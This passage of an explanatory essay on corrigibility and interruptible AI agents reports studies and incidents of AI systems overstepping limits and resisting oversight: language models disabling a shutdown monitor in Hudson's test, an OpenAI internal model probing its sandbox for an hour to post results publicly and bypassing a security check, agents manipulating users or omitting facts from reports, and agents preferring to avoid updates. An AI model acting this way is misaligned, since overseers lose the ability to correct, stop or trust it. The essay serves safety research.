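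Hudson therefore advises designers to make disrupting the update channel at least slightly disadvantageous for the agent. This can be hard to arrange, since non-refundable bookings are often cheaper. The transformed agent would take the discount, because it predicts outcomes as if no change will happen.

The guarantee also covers only updates sent through designated channels, which for the workshop would be the organiser's own messages.

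The ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* extends the result to overrides that come mid-action. If the agent sets out to buy six train tickets and the organiser stops it after two, the interruption doesn't lower its score, because it received that score when it chose to buy them. Hudson also proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, any goal with this property must reward the choice of an action rather than its consequences. The proof covers only the agent's incentives, so someone still has to build a ticket-buying routine, or a drill, that can stop halfway.

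Giving the agent its score early also leaves it less reason to tamper with the system that calculates the score, which it might try to do if it learned to value the score itself. By the time it could carry out the tampering, it has already received the score for that step, and later scores are not part of its goal.

If an agent hands the catering to a second agent, the second one may not accept changes. Hudson's extension lets the first agent reject updates to all the agents it creates, then applies the same transformation, with a large penalty for creating any agent that resists updates. The designers must be able to recognise the actions that would create such an agent. Hudson assumes a known list of these actions, and suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

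### Two experiments on a grid

In Hudson's first experiment, based on one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time, and the agent could switch off each tile by pressing a button. One tile represented the designated channel and the other an undesignated one. Hudson wanted the agent to switch off only the undesignated tile and to accept shutdown from the designated one. The table gives the results over 64 training runs when the undesignated tile was already off.

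| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Switched off the signal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Small reward for accepting | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| Unable to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Like the agent that booked the non-refundable hall, the agent that couldn't refuse obeyed every signal it received, but in most runs it had made sure no signal would come. The transformed agent accepted shutdown about as often as the designated tile sent a signal, and it reached the target every time the tile was off.

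The comparison probably understates the effect of the large reward a little. Hudson first trained all the agents on routes in which they refused shutdown, so they may have accepted it too rarely afterwards to learn how much reward it brought.

In the second experiment, agents earned a point for every fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agents to ignore the supervision while picking and to accept the update. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of runs and the agent with a large reward for accepting in 96%. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 95% and 74%. The standard agent accepted an update in only about 5% of runs in either setting. The agent that couldn't refuse updates avoided triggering them instead. Where fruit was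 plentiful, it picked an average of 5.4 ripe fruits per run but only 0.3 supervised ones.

These experiments show that agents can learn the transformed goal in very simple worlds, where they can also learn accurate predictions. A workshop agent would have to predict what would happen if it rejected the organiser's changes, even though it is being trained to accept them. Hudson suggests that, early in training, the agent's decisions to accept could sometimes be treated as rejections, so that it experiences both outcomes.

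Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that no honest solution could pass, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them cheating. When the prompt told them to avoid being caught and explained how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without disabling it, so the result mainly shows that the models followed an explicit instruction. It doesn't test whether training on the transformed goal would remove a reason to resist.

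### If the training fails

To apply the transformation, the designers have to give the agent a working way to refuse, at least during training. If the agent doesn't learn the new goal properly, having that option could leave the organiser worse off. In the first experiment, the standard agent had the same option and refused shutdown in 86% of runs. Removing the option before the agent starts booking real halls would be safer, but an agent that still had its original goal could then go back to booking non-refundable ones.

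An agent that has learned the goal properly will accept any update that comes through the designated channel, so the designers also have to control who can use that channel. Hudson warns that someone could use updates to replace an agent's broadly beneficial goal with one that serves private interests. If a speaker who wants the event in York gets into the organiser's email account, the agent will move the workshop as readily as if the organiser had asked.

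## Plans built so that they can be changed or stopped

An agent with no reason to prevent a change may also have no reason to prepare for one. Suppose the hall prices are reversed, so the refundable hall costs 1 point more than the non-refundable one. There is a 30% chance that the organiser will change the plan, which would lose her a 5-point deposit on the non-refundable hall. The refundable hall saves her 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average for an extra 1 point, so the agent should book it.

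An agent with the transformed goal that Hudson proposes would book the non-refundable hall. It scores each hall as if it will reject every change, so it never expects to lose the deposit and scores this hall 10 and the other 9. An agent with utility indifference would make the same choice, because its compensation for a change also covers the deposit. Either agent would move the workshop to York when asked, but the organiser would lose 5 points that she could have protected by giving up 1.

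In general, let p be the chance of a change, L the loss that a change would cause under the cheaper plan, and f the price of avoiding that loss. Flexibility is worth buying when

pL > f.

With these prices, the refundable hall is the better choice if the chance of a change is above 20%.

### Preparing for a change without discouraging it

The designers could subtract the organiser's expected loss from the agent's score. The non-refundable hall would then score 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the agent would book the refundable one for 9. But this works only if the agent uses the same 30% chance of a change for both halls. In the earlier example, booking the non-refundable hall lowered that chance to 10%, because moving would cost the organiser money. If the agent used the 10% forecast, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the non-refundable hall would score 9.5. The agent would then have a reason to deter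 changes, although the penalty was meant to make it prepare for them.

The goal therefore needs to include both the organiser's losses after a change and a chance of change that the agent's choices cannot affect. A method called causal indifference provides the second of these. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

H is the human's instruction, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "carry on". R_N is the agent's ordinary score for the task, and R_S is its score when the instruction is to shut down. do(H = 0) means the agent calculates what would happen if something outside its control set the instruction to 0. In this calculation, its own actions can't make either instruction more likely, so it gains nothing by steering the human towards one of them, though it does gain by being ready for both.

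For the choice of hall, the designers could treat the change to York as the second case, weight the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3, and count the organiser's losses in the second. The refundable hall then scores 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6, and the other scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The designers have to include the deposit in R_S themselves, because R_S in Carey and Everitt's result penalises only a failure to shut down. An agent scored that way would still book the cheaper hall.

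Somebody also has to choose the weights. The organiser's past workshops are an obvious source, but if earlier agents discouraged her from changing her plans, her record will understate how often she wants to change them.

Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the human well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent can earn a small bonus by manipulating a person, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown she wants. The agent takes the bonus because its calculation treats her instruction as fixed. Similarly, a workshop agent might leave the hall's broken lift out of a progress report if cheerful reports scored better.

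The imagined instructions can also mislead the agent about people. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, points out that the agent ignores most of what is likely to happen, so it has strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. For example, when it imagines that no message arrives from the organiser, it might picture her trying to send one and finding her email broken. It could then spend money preparing for whatever she would do next.

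### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also define the result that such methods should achieve, which they call shutdown instructability. In their model, the agent acts, the human gives an instruction, and the agent then decides whether to obey. S = 0 means that the agent and any agents working for it have shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human. The decision to obey is separate from S because an agent may try to stop but be unable to stop work it has handed to others.

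An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human tells the agent to shut down, it does, along with its sub-agents.
- **Vigilance:** whenever E[U | i] < E[U_{S=0} | i], H = 0. Here i is the information the human has, and U_{S=0} is what the outcome would be worth if the agent shut down. She therefore asks for a shutdown whenever, as far as she can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
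- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down does not leave her worse off than some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

Together these imply that E[U] ≥ 0, so on average the agent benefits her or at least does no harm. Whatever information she has, if continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does, so she gets the value of a shutdown. Otherwise she gets at least that value. Averaging over everything she might learn gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and the right-hand side is at least zero by caution.

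An agent without caution could make stopping it more harmful than letting it continue. Suppose it makes every booking through accounts that only it can use, so that the organiser would lose 50 by shutting it down, and then runs the workshop so badly that she loses 20. Although the agent would obey an order to stop, a vigilant organiser wouldn't give one, because she would lose more by stopping it.

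Taken strictly, caution would rule out both halls, because stopping before the workshop would leave the organiser down by 1 with the refundable hall and by 5 with the non-refundable one. But the designers can choose what level of loss counts as zero. If she is willing to lose 2 on an abandoned workshop, the refundable hall passes and the non-refundable one fails. Because caution depends on what stopping would cost, however unlikely she is to stop, the non-refundable hall would still fail if the chance of a change were only 10%, even though the refundable hall wouldn't then be worth its price.

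Vigilance depends on the human's behaviour, so an agent can be shutdown instructable with one person and not with another. Suppose the agent's weekly summary shows that it has booked two caterers. An organiser who reads the summary will stop it, but one who is on holiday won't. For the second organiser to be vigilant, the agent might have to delay binding steps until she returns. An organiser who stopped the agent every time would also count as vigilant, but the agent would never finish organising her workshop.

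Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when letting it run would be at least as good for the human as shutting it down, even if her values and behaviour changed, provided the change didn't make her less vigilant. An agent that merely guesses her current wishes correctly may fail this test, because it might ignore her if those wishes changed.

Causal indifference comes closer to shutdown instructability than utility indifference does. A utility-indifferent agent might still hand the catering to a second agent that nobody can stop, so Carey and Everitt's result for utility indifference has to assume that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it does first. Their result for causal indifference assumes only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent has a reason to find it. Both results also assume that the human will stay vigilant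 if the agent has no interest in influencing her, but their manipulation example shows that this can be false.

Putting the definition directly into an agent's goal is hard, because vigilance and caution both depend on U, which represents what the human values. Designers who could write down U could tell the agent to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require specifying U in full.

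### Work that continues after the agent stops

In one thought experiment, an AI's owner tells it to paint a car pink, and it builds tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. When the owner presses the shutdown button, the AI switches off, but the machines go on copying themselves and painting.

The plan would be "abortable" if the AI had given every machine, including the copies, a way to self-destruct on command. The owner could then abort at any time, and the unfinished job and the abort together would have very little effect on the world. Unlike the abort procedures described earlier, which clean up after a task, this requirement also limits how the AI may do the task. The AI should use a brush instead if it can't build machines that reliably pass the self-destruct mechanism on to their copies.

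An agent organising a workshop can also leave jobs running after the organiser switches it off, such as weekly reminders to the guests and automatic payments to the venue. To make this part of the plan abortable, the agent could keep a list of every scheduled job and make sure the organiser can cancel each one without its help.

"Very little effect" is hard to define, however. Telling 80 guests that the workshop is cancelled affects all of them, so an agent trying to leave as little trace as possible might delete the invitations from their inboxes instead. The designers need to specify which effects of an abort they want, such as guests finding out in time to make other plans.

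### Putting reversible steps first

A planner can also make changes cheaper through the order in which it does things. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Compare caterers' prices |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Save a draft programme |
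| Compensable | The agent can make up for it, at a cost | Book a train ticket |
| Irreversible | Nothing can make up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Make a payment that nobody will refund |

They argue that what an agent has already done limits how far it can change its plan, and that even a better planner can't unsend an email. The agent should therefore compare caterers and draft the programme before it pays for anything. Some of this work may be wasted, though. If the agent drafts a programme for a hall with two rooms and then can only get a hall with one, it has to start the draft again.

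Ordering the steps this way requires knowing each step's class. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring the class of each tool an agent can use. It explicitly covers the disclosure of information, which matters because nobody can make a speaker forget an address. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each action is when the agent is about to take it. According to *Can You Undo It?*, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed action and rejects actions that score too low. A fixed label is simpler, but it can become wrong, for instance when the free cancellation period for a hall ends.

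The order of actions also matters when the agent has to go back. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point just before it, and undoes or compensates for everything after that point. They prove that returning to this point takes the least work if going back further always takes more. In the workshop example, the agent reserved the hall before it confirmed the speakers, so after "make it York" the method would cancel the speakers as well as the hall. If the agent had confirmed the speakers first, it would have kept them.

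Zhai and colleagues tested the method in 1,008 simulated runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and compared it with several alternatives. It discarded an average of 0.78 finished actions per run, while starting again discarded 11.41. Their results scored about the same for quality, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79. Since the method discarded less than one action per run on average, there was usually little finished work after the conflict, so the test provides little evidence about cases like the speakers.

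### Delaying the choices that bind

Some choices can stay open after the rest of the plan is settled. The agent can book a lunch for "between 40 and 60 people", or shortlist two caterers and choose between them on the last day that both accept orders. While the agent waits, though, the options may disappear or become more expensive.

Suppose the agent could wait a week before paying the non-refundable deposit, and there is a 20% chance that the organiser will change her mind during that week. Waiting saves 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average. If there is a 10% chance that she will still want Leeds but find the hall gone, and a replacement would cost an extra 12, waiting loses 1.2 on average, so the agent should book now. If that chance were 5%, waiting would lose only 0.6, so the agent should wait.

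Delay also causes problems for other people. The speakers can't book childcare until they know the date, and a caterer may refuse an order without a headcount. If an agent leaves every choice open until the last moment, the organiser can change anything about the workshop, but it may be too late for anyone to attend.

### Running independent branches in parallel

Finding a hall and confirming speakers don't depend on each other, so the agent can do both at once. If the organiser then changes the city, the agent can keep confirming speakers while it replans the search for a hall. The whole plan also takes less time. But the agent may have made more commitments by the time a change arrives. If each branch makes one booking a day, an agent working on three branches at once will have six bookings to reconsider after two days, while an agent working on one branch at a time will have two.

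A pause or stop must also reach every branch, and common software for building agents often fails to ensure this. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for language-model agents. Five let a developer require human approval before an action, but in all five the approval request paused only its own branch, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. So while the organiser was deciding whether to approve the Leeds deposit, another branch could email the Leeds address to all the speakers. If she then rejected the deposit, the speakers would already have the wrong address.

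Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions due in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A developer using LangGraph could therefore reduce the problem by keeping consequential actions out of any step that requests approval, though the plan would run more slowly.

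Cancelling a run was unreliable too. Khan tested a tool running on a separate thread in five frameworks, and in all five the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. An organiser could see "cancelled" on her screen and still be billed for a booking made a moment later.

Khan's remedy is to route every outside action through a separate program, SoundGate, which holds actions during a pause and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. A designer could similarly send "stop" directly to the process that issues CASPER's commands. SoundGate blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. It cannot stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

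### Stopping work that the agent has delegated

If the agent has handed the catering to a second agent, cancelling the work means sending that agent a request. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls available in several systems. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel everything, and it doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. In most of the systems, work already under way stops only if the program doing it acts on the request to stop or if the process running it is killed.

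Killing a subtask's process can leave the plan with a wrong record of what has been done. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager can cancel running subtasks by killing their processes. If it cancels one without removing it from the plan, later subtasks treat that dependency as satisfied and go ahead. If the workshop agent cancelled "find a hall" without removing it, the subtask that orders catering could start without an address. The manager can avoid this by removing the cancelled subtask and updating the dependencies of every subtask that relied on it. The time already spent on the cancelled subtask is lost either way.

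A sub-agent's time limit also needs to fit within its parent's. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents based on small language models, a sub-agent gets half of its parent's time by default. If a chain of five agents had one minute in total to clean up, the same rule would give the second agent 30 seconds and the fifth just under four. That may be too short for the last agent, which often deals with outside parties such as the caterer.

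### A guarantee that covers new agents

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a formal guarantee for agents that can create others. The agent adds up five scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅:

1. waiting for human approval before it acts
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding effects that close off future options
5. doing the task.

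The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating any of the first four. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is to ask first, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize side effects, and then do the task as well as those rules allow.

The result for longer tasks also covers learned scores, which will contain errors. Let T be the number of rounds, γ the discount factor, ε a measure of the errors in the scores and the planning, and C a constant that depends on the weights. The chance that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

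εC(1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

The theorem assumes that any agent the AI creates inherits the same scores and weights, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a catering agent that another company built.

The theorem also requires the agent to care very little about the future. Nayebi defines three safety margins,

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,
Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,
Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅,

where B is the largest possible task score and c is at most 1. Each margin must be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. If m is the smallest margin, these definitions make α₂, α₃ and α₄ each greater than m, and α₁ greater than 2m. M is therefore more than 5m, and the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/11.

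An agent with such a low γ values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, so it is poorly suited to organising a workshop. A low γ also makes the bound very loose. With γ = 1/12 and eight rounds, one for each step of the workshop, the sum in brackets is about 39 million. The bound is then useful only if the errors are minute, although a real agent might fail far less often than the bound allows. The 2025 version of Nayebi's paper suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. Under this theorem that wouldn't be enough, because no choice of weights allows a γ of 1/11 or more.

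Nayebi also gives a condition under which the human benefits overall. Every round in which the agent behaves safely must have an expected task score of at least B. B is also the highest possible score, so every such round would have to be perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

A drawback of giving approval strict priority is that the agent has to ask before every action, including harmless ones. Even the eight-step workshop needs at least eight answers from the organiser.

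If an attacker alters one of the agents, it may lose the values it inherited. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. This is a reason to delegate work for a limited period. The organiser could give the catering agent a payment card that expires on Friday unless she renews it. Once the card expired, the agent could no longer spend her money, even if it had missed or ignored a message to stop. The drawback is that the agent would be unable to buy lunch if she forgot to renew the card.

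## How language-model agents handle changes in the middle of a task

Today, an organiser would probably have a workshop arranged by a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads a record of everything so far and writes the next action. A planner like O-Plan or CASPER stores the city as a value in its plan and can find the steps that depend on it, but a language-model agent may have no such structure. Its plan may be a few sentences it wrote earlier, and the instruction "make it York" is just another line in the record, after the original request, pages of search results and the agent's own notes about Leeds.

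If tickets to Leeds then appear on the organiser's bill, the agent may never have registered her message, or may have lost track of it later. It may have misunderstood her, perhaps thinking that only the speakers' dinner should move. Or it may have understood her and bought the tickets anyway. The bill would be the same in every case, but an agent that forgot the message needs a better memory, while one that disobeyed it needs training to obey.

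### A change of mind on the web

Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from 165 existing tasks in which an agent operates realistic websites: a forum, a coding platform, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. For each task, they had a language model rewrite the request so that something was missing, wrong or unnecessary, and write a later message from the user correcting the problem. They checked all of these by hand. They then ran each agent on the altered request to count its actions, replayed the run, and delivered the user's message after 60% of those actions.

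The table shows the share of tasks in which each of the six models met the user's final request. Figures in brackets are for runs where the message never arrived.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
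| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts of tasks. Its captions for revisions and retractions swap two labels, so the table follows the definitions in the main text, which fit the paper's other results.)

The models that adapted did so quickly. When the message added to the request, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message, and 20 more actions raised this only to 55%. The other models also levelled off after about ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did so later.

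It is hard to know how much the interruption contributed to these seemingly poor scores, because Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs only with runs that never received the message, not with runs in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start. The interruption did very little harm if Opus would have succeeded in 60% of tasks with the full request, but a lot if it would have succeeded in 80%. Zhai and colleagues could measure the loss because their test included an agent that knew about the change from the start.

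The retraction results have another weakness. The designers intended every message to be one an agent would get the wrong answer without, but Opus met the final request in 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the message. This can happen when the retracted condition makes no difference. For example, if someone asks for the cheapest hall with parking and then drops the parking requirement, an agent that missed the second message is still right if the cheapest hall has parking.

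An added requirement hardly changed the number of actions the models took, with average changes ranging from about one fewer to 0.8 more. The effect was mostly extra writing. Qwen3 produced an average of 38 more tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, and Haiku produced 1,699 more, 44% above its uninterrupted runs. Haiku's increase was largest in tasks that it failed both with and without the message, averaging 2,624 tokens. A designer could perhaps treat lengthy deliberation some time after the organiser's message as a warning sign that the agent might do better to ask her what she meant.

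In another test, the request needed several corrections, and the user supplied up to three, one at a time. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no corrections to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Some improvement is expected, because each correction gave the agent more accurate information. DeepSeek's score fell from 21.2% with two corrections to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is only one task in 165.

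None of these messages invalidates finished work, so even a perfect score would show only that an agent can take in new information and finish the task. It would not show that the agent can handle a change that affects a completed step, such as a hall it has already booked. The scoring also does not measure how much of the earlier work the agent keeps, whereas the travel-planning benchmark did.

### Changing the answer but not the work

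In one of the tasks, an agent notices and acknowledges a change but still gets it wrong. The user wants to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the map, fills in the starting point and presses "Go". Then the user asks it to start from Randyland instead.

In the failed run that Zou and colleagues describe, the agent treats the user's new starting point as a remark about the answer. It leaves the old starting point in the "From" box, so the map still shows the old route and the agent reports times for a journey the user no longer wants to make. In the successful run, the agent drops its earlier assumption, edits the box, and has the map recalculate the route before reporting the times.

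In the workshop example, the same mistake would give the organiser a programme with "York" at the top and directions from Leeds station at the bottom. The agent would have failed to trace what depended on the city. This isn't quite the same as failing to notice or understand the change, since the agent could probably have said which city she wanted. A planner that records dependencies would at least have had a list of things to check, and a language-model agent could keep one too.

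Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable web agents often continue with out-of-date assumptions. The agents' success rates don't show how often this caused a failure, because an agent that never took in the message and one that forgot to edit the box both count as failures.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message can also arrive while the model is still thinking. Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer, which can take several minutes on a hard programming problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) recorded models' reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue. Their main results cover three fairly small models that anyone can download and run: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral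 Small 1.2.

Some interruptions told the model to stop reasoning and answer at once. Earlier interruptions usually led to less accurate answers. On harder problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as normal. In programming tasks, they sometimes kept reasoning in code comments, even when the researchers forced them to start writing the program immediately. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. If an organiser wrote "stop looking and just tell me the best hall so far", the agent might write several more pages of comparison before naming a hall.

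Other interruptions only asked the model to hurry. On easy problems this did little harm. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by as much as 30%. The researchers call this panic, which they defined as stopping after using less than 1% of the space the model had left for reasoning. When the request came near the end, the model sometimes wrote more in response to it than it would have needed to finish.

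The interruptions most like "make it York" corrected the problem itself. For example, in one programming problem a jury awarded scores from 0 to y, and the correction changed the range to 1 to y. Late corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after a correction to what they call self-doubt, in which the model notices that the correction contradicts the original problem, treats the correction as possibly wrong, and carries on as before. GPT-OSS rarely did this. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the errors, and checked qualitatively that its labels made sense.

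Self-doubt is different from missing the message. The models had read it, and the instructions at the start had told them to expect updates and use them, but they chose the wrong one of two conflicting statements. An agent could make the same mistake if it read "make it York" after a request for Leeds and decided that the organiser had mistyped.

After each correction, Wu and colleagues added a short passage to the prompt, written in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder mathematics and the programming, where Qwen3 in particular still did poorly. A reworded version worked about as well.

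This remedy is risky because the model hadn't verified anything. It became more willing to accept the correction only because it read a sentence saying that the check had been done. If a speaker who preferred York got a similar sentence into an email the agent reads, the agent might accept that too. The program around the model should therefore add such a sentence only to messages from the organiser's own channel.

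The test may also have encouraged self-doubt. In the main experiments, the researchers put the correction in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where messages from other people don't normally appear. When they sent it as an ordinary new message from the user, accuracy was better than with the unexplained insertion, though slightly worse than with the insertion and the extra passage together. Part of the 60% drop may therefore be due to how the correction was delivered. Developers of software that passes messages to a working agent should test where those messages have the most effect.

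Continuing after a correction usually took less computation than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, total computation was at most 110% of what the original reasoning needed, even when the correction came late. Restarting is still a reasonable fallback for a confused agent when only reasoning would be lost, but much less so once the agent has taken real actions, such as booking a hall.

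Larger models handled corrections better, up to a point. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models responded appropriately, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model struggled even with simple arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on the leading commercial models because the companies don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning as it is produced. Developers have released more capable models since both studies, so the scores are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

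### Forgetting during a long run

An agent may follow an instruction at first and lose track of it hours later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. After OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember instructions over long runs, it kept behaving as intended for longer, but the report doesn't give figures for the improvement.

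Suppose the organiser changes Leeds to York on Monday morning and the agent finishes on Wednesday. By then its record may contain hundreds of pages, many of them from Monday's search for halls in Leeds. If the agent's software shortens the record to save space, it might keep the original request, which is at the top, and drop the correction. To prevent this, the developers could store the current goal and any standing limits in a short list, update it whenever the organiser changes her mind, and show it to the model before every action. CASPER and similar planners don't have this problem because they keep only the current set of goals.

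A list wouldn't help with an agent that has read the limit and decided to work around it.

### Getting round a restriction

The same internal model also disobeyed its users during a test in which it looked for faster ways to train a small language model. They told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Its restricted environment should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted the results publicly.

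The model might have chosen GitHub over Slack because it was mistaken about whose instructions counted, as if the workshop agent had followed a line on a venue's website telling event organisers to announce their programme early. The hour it spent getting out is harder to explain as a mistake. Earlier models typically stopped and went back to the user when they met such a barrier, but according to OpenAI, this one often kept trying.

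OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited the model's method. Nobody was hurt, and the method was useful, but the incident shows that a quick reaction can do little once an agent has disclosed something.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automatic security check blocked it, the model found a way past the check. It said openly that it was doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning, so forgetting or misunderstanding cannot explain its behavior. An agent's honesty about its actions is therefore not enough to control it if nobody reads what it writes until afterwards.

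OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each seem acceptable can together produce a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI tested it by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is only a rough check, because a recreated run doesn't always match the original.

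These models broke limits that people had set beforehand, whereas the workshop organiser changes her instruction partway through the task. The cases are still relevant to her, because "don't book anything else in Leeds" becomes a limit as soon as she sends it. An agent that spends an hour trying to get round a technical barrier may also give little weight to a written instruction.

Language models have also interfered with shutdown in tests such as Hudson's coding experiment, although the prompt there pushed them towards it. In both Hudson's tests and OpenAI's incidents, the models were pursuing a task someone had given them. A model can resist being stopped because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task, even if it has no wish to survive.

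### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave when people redirect or stop them. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

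The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and if it can't complete a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than work around the rules. Under that last requirement, OpenAI's model should have reported that it couldn't post to GitHub. Likewise, a workshop agent whose payment card stops working should tell the organiser rather than search her email for another card.

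The rule will sometimes stop an agent for no good reason. A website might block it because of a temporary fault, or the organiser might have set a spending limit of £500 without knowing that every hall in York costs £520. In both cases the agent would fail a task she would gladly have let it complete. But she can easily raise the limit, whereas she may not find out that an agent has ignored it until the bill arrives. The harm is mostly delay, which is longer if the agent runs overnight and nobody is awake to answer.

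OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. Under it, models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. On this reading, "make it York" replaces the request for Leeds because it is the organiser's latest and clearest statement of what she wants. The agent should also ask about the deposit, which she didn't mention but probably cares about.

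The word "ordinarily" leaves some room for judgement. This is useful when an instruction contains an obvious mistake, such as the organiser typing the wrong year. It is less welcome when an agent that has worked for her for a long time believes its own idea of what she values is more accurate than her message. Microsoft's draft leaves less room for judgement about shutdown, since a model that must accept being stopped doesn't have to work out whether stopping serves her interests.

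A document like this can change a model's behaviour only if the developer trains the model on it or otherwise puts it into practice. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of whether models will fail tasks when the code requires it.

### A halt that doesn't need the model's cooperation

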